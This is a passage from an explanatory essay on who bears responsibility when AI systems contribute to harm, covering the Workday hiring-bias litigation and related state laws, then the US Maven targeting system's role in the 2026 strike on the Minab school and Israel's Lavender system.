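Disclosure would help the people who joined the Workday case, many of whom can't show that the software scored them. A right to correct the file would help them less. Mobley's CV lists his 1995 graduation, from which software could infer that he is over forty. The date is accurate, so he would have nothing to correct even if the model lowered his score because of it. Someone has to compare many applicants' scores to discover that kind of bias.

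### What the states require

California has gone furthest in writing the agent theory into its rules. Its October 2025 regulations define an agent as anyone who, on an employer's behalf, performs a function the employer traditionally exercises, including through an automated system. The regulations resemble Lin's 2024 order and the applicants' latest complaint, but the regulators and the applicants' lawyers both finished their texts after Lin had ruled. Chang therefore overstates the case in calling the drafters independent and the similarity strong evidence that the theory is sound.

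California's law may also protect people who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 Lin allowed such claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday had objected that applying California law made no sense when a Texan applied to a Texan employer. Lin also held that an agent is directly liable under this law for its own actions, so applicants do not first have to prove a case against an employer.

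In the same order, she let Jill Hughes, another applicant, pursue a disability claim. Hughes alleges that such software can infer poor health from medical leave or from employment gaps consistent with treatment, which would make the leave and gaps proxies for disability.

Colorado's legislature passed a law in 2024 that gave developers and deployers separate duties to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but postponed it in 2025. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

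New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools and publish a summary. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 a day per violation. A published audit avoids the problem of privilege. But the required audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not reveal the age bias that the 15,000 applicants allege. The EU's AI Act will treat recruitment software as high-risk from December 2027.

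### Dividing the fault and the bill

If a court holds both the vendor and the employer liable, each one's share of the fault will depend on what it did. Suppose a model has learned from past hires to mark down people who graduated in the 1990s. The vendor trained the model and only the vendor can retrain it, so most of the fault is the vendor's. If the employer adds its own rule rejecting anyone with a gap in their CV, the employer is at fault for those rejections.

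Often the vendor and the employer will both have contributed to an unfair rejection. A vendor might sell grades that are slightly unfair to older people, and an employer might leave every application graded below "strong" unread. The same model would do less harm if the employer set a lower cutoff or had a recruiter read some of the lower-graded applications. Lin has not ruled on how a court should divide damages between them.

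An employer and its software vendor can settle in advance part of the question of who pays for biased rejections. They do this through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court orders the employer to pay $10 million because the vendor's model was biased, and the vendor has agreed to cover such losses up to the amount of one year's fees, which is $200,000. The employer still bears $9.8 million. If the contract instead makes the employer cover the vendor's losses, the employer could also have to pay a judgment against the vendor.

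These clauses bind only the companies that sign them, so a rejected applicant can still sue either one. An indemnity may also be worth little if the company that gave it can't pay.

Chang sees indemnity contracts as the answer to fears about the industry. The law would hold the vendor liable for decisions that employers delegate to it, and the vendor and employer could then negotiate who pays. Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers.

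Liability works best if the cost falls on whoever can prevent the harm. A vendor that must pay when its model's grades are biased has a reason to test and fix the model. If its contracts pass the whole cost to employers, it has less reason to do so, and the employers cannot retrain the model themselves. A large employer could refuse such a clause or insist on seeing the bias tests before signing, but a small one would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

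## Military target lists and the strike on the school in Minab

Workday answers rejected applicants by saying that employers make the hiring decisions. Armed forces that use software to find targets similarly say that a person approves every strike. But a target list, unlike a hiring tool, harms the people it selects. An investigator who visits a wrongly selected benefit claimant can at least clear her, but nobody visits a wrongly selected building in enemy territory, so officers have to find the mistake in files and satellite images before the strike.

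### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military, combines intelligence from many sources, proposes and ranks possible targets, and passes them to people for approval. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for militant hideouts. In February 2024, according to Airwars, a US official said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria.

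*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current system, which merges radar signals, electronic communications and imagery into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can request a list of missile batteries, for example, ranked by strategic importance, and the system also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapons. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which the government has since barred from military work in a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

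Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and they measure how well software interprets an image, whereas the problem in Minab began with an outdated database entry.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. American planners had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, so the similar figures do not prove that forces struck whatever the software suggested. Klare cites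 a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the daily average.

Officials describe Maven as decision support. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But people familiar with the planning told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*) that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, which together make up much of targeting. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality".

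Both descriptions can be accurate. An officer may approve every strike that is carried out and still reject almost nothing on the list. The test from the SCHUFA case, how strongly people rely on the output, would help, but it would require a count of the recommendations that officers rejected, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published.

### The strike

On the morning of Saturday 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. About 260 pupils were present, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

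Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media first reported at least 175. In April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

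In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist objects that the early totals came only from the Iranian government, and asks what boys were doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's count includes 73 boys. The Washington Post interviewed a father who lost two sons there, although a media organisation with government ties sat in on the call. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead to details on body bags and caskets. The exact death toll remains uncertain, but the strike almost certainly killed scores of children.

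The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The Washington Post found from satellite images that walls had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The American target database still classified it as a military facility. Each location in that database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this entry was "probably" either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

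According to The Decoder, one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

The Decoder also repeats a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The Los Angeles Times describes an image from 2018 that already shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. If both reports are right, anyone who looked closely should have seen a school even in the old imagery.

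### What investigators have found

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, under a general from outside the chain of command that carried out the strike. Its report is still secret, but officials involved described it to the Los Angeles Times. They said the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was among those Maven recommended for the first day. They blamed outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule and too much reliance on AI. Some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

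The officials also pointed to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. These teams help draw up "no strike" lists that include schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that "a handful" of posts came back for the Iran campaign. No member of the team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubt about the site.

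According to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that US forces had struck the school and that the building was "the intended point of impact", rather than collateral damage from the attack on the base next door. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

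### What nobody has established

People had classified the school building as military in the target database, apparently long before the war. AI may have helped put it on the list of targets for the first day. The best evidence for this is the officials' account of Maven's recommendation, but those officials are anonymous and the report they describe is secret.

Earlier accounts described a smaller role for AI. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology, and the Asser Institute inferred that Claude was probably not the main cause. These accounts are compatible with the later one, because Maven could have passed on a human mistake.

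It is unknown whether Maven's ranking moved the school up the list, whether Claude processed the school's file, and whether planners would have chosen the site without either system. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the target, or confirmed that Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target.

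The reason for the strike is in dispute. Some of the Post's sources said that planners had identified the building as a factory, while others said that an arms depot in the same area was a target. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If the mission is right, the old entry only partly explains the strike.

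### How a fast list passes on an old error

Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. Suppose 20 officers have ten hours each to check a list, or 200 hours in all, and 1% of the entries are out of date.

| | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check each | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
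| Outdated entries on the list | 1 | 10 |
| Share of these that officers catch (invented) | 90% | 50% |
| Outdated entries that remain, on average | 0.1 | 5 |

The list is ten times as long, but 50 times as many errors get through, because there are more errors to catch and less time to catch each one. The software has not introduced any errors of its own.

Automation can also remove checks that nobody planned. A person who spends an hour compiling a file may notice a football pitch in a photograph even if her instructions don't mention one.

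A ranking may make an old error even more dangerous. Central Command wanted to hit the Guard's navy on the first day, and the school's entry described it as a Guard facility. If Maven ranked targets by how well they served that aim, the false classification would have raised the school's rank. Even a faithful explanation, that the site ranked high because it was listed as a Guard facility, would not have exposed the mistake.

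In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, Palantir and the staff who expected Maven to flag stale data had different contracts in mind. The Asser Institute states that such platforms have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. If Maven had such a function, it is unclear whether anyone had switched it on. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has added a feature since the strike that re-examines the underlying intelligence, and the feature has caught some anomalies. As with the fire department's list, the anomalies it has caught cannot alone show how many errors it misses.

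### Lavender and the selection of people

Two years earlier, Yuval Abraham (2024) had described a more direct use of AI in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that around 10% of the names were errors.

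At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 205 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate applied to the full list, about 3,700 people on it would have been marked by mistake.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the army's statement that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Abraham's sources did not dispute that a person approved each name, but they did dispute that 20 seconds was enough time to examine a target.

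If those sources are right, Lavender wrongly inferred from patterns in data that some people were militants, and a better classifier might have helped. In Minab, the known mistake was already in the records, and somebody needed to correct the entry.

### The responsibility gap

*The Responsibility Gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) named the responsibility gap, and *Killer Robots* (Robert Sparrow, 2007) applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets.

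1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns follows rules that no person wrote, so in new situations neither its developer nor its user can reliably predict or control what it will do.
3. When such a machine does harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent, they are not to blame.
4. The machine is not to blame either. Sparrow's reason is that blame implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
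5. So people have died and nobody is fairly to blame.

Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but whom we cannot properly hold responsible.

The argument fits Minab badly because officers approved the target and the known error did not come from anything a machine had learned. The error was also foreseeable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Washington Post he had warned since the project's early days that supplying "current and accurate data" was the biggest challenge. Anyone could have predicted that 1,000 targets drawn from old records would include some mistakes, though not that this particular school would be hit.

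A weaker version of the gap remains. The analyst knew the site had changed but presumably didn't know that anyone would attack it, and the officer who approved the attack may not have known about the change. Large organisations could divide knowledge this way long before AI. Software makes this worse when it gives each person a reason to believe that the check has already happened elsewhere.

### Who chose the tempo and the checks

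Commanders and politicians had control that the analyst and the approving officer lacked. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Hegseth cut the civilian-protection teams, and planners decided not to involve those who were left. The fire chief who stops at 1,000 visits chooses a risk, even though she doesn't know which building will burn. So did whoever decided how many targets to hit in a day and how much checking each would get.

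They could defend the speed of the attack. Planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a slower attack might have led to other deaths. That may justify accepting some risk of error, but it does not show that nobody was responsible, and they should explain how much risk they accepted and why.

It is harder to connect senior officials' choices to this school. The database entry had been wrong for years while the protection teams were at full strength, and a review might have missed the error again. Senior officials can still be to blame for taking an excessive risk, even if no one can prove that a slower campaign would have spared these children. If the Pentagon disciplines only the officer who approved the target, that officer may become a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame for a schedule and a database that others controlled.

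### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate treats several problems as one. It distinguishes four gaps, each of which can occur without the others.

| Gap | What is missing | In Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is fairly to blame | Probably not a true gap, because several people took avoidable risks |
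| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part | The approving officer may know only that the file listed a Guard facility |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to citizens | The Pentagon has not released its findings |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Staff expected Maven to flag stale data, and Palantir says that was not its job |

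The clearest failure is in public accountability, and AI did not cause it. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Draft bills in Congress would force the report's release.

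AI probably did the most damage to active responsibility. Even before Maven, it was unclear which office had to update the entry, and the software gave staff another reason to think the job was not theirs. Punishing an officer would not fix this, and publishing the report would help only if the Pentagon then assigned the job to someone.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a remedy. The whole system, including its staff, should respond to the reasons that matter, such as the presence of children. At least one person should understand what the technology can do and their own responsibility for its effects. In the Minab case, the analyst's note contained such a reason, but it never reached the people choosing targets.

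### Duties of precaution

The law of war applies even if philosophers can't agree on who is to blame. Human Rights Watch points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and that duty is the same whether a person or a computer proposed the target. In the Asser Institute's analysis, Marta Bo argues that if planners gave an AI system outdated data, this would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

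What is feasible in war is open to argument, but a basic check would have taken little time. Spending ten minutes on a recent image of each of 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one long day for 17 analysts. Ten minutes would not settle every case, but it should have been enough to notice a playground. The Israeli army has said that it and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war.

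Criminal guilt is harder to prove than a failure of precaution. Bo explains that such a failure is not in itself a war crime, though a gross one can be evidence of intent or recklessness. The UN mission concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk" of striking a civilian building and acted recklessly. That finding concerns a state, whereas to convict a commander, prosecutors would have to show what that commander knew, and a note in an unconnected system is not proof of that. Bo adds that AI can make the evidence harder to reconstruct, because investigators may be unable to trace how a recommendation was produced. She suggests that militaries keep detailed logs of such decisions.

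Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that a government responsible for violating the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation, investigate its forces, and prosecute where appropriate. If the strike was unlawful, the United States would owe the families a remedy even if no individual's share of the fault were large enough for a criminal trial. As of October 2026, it had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.
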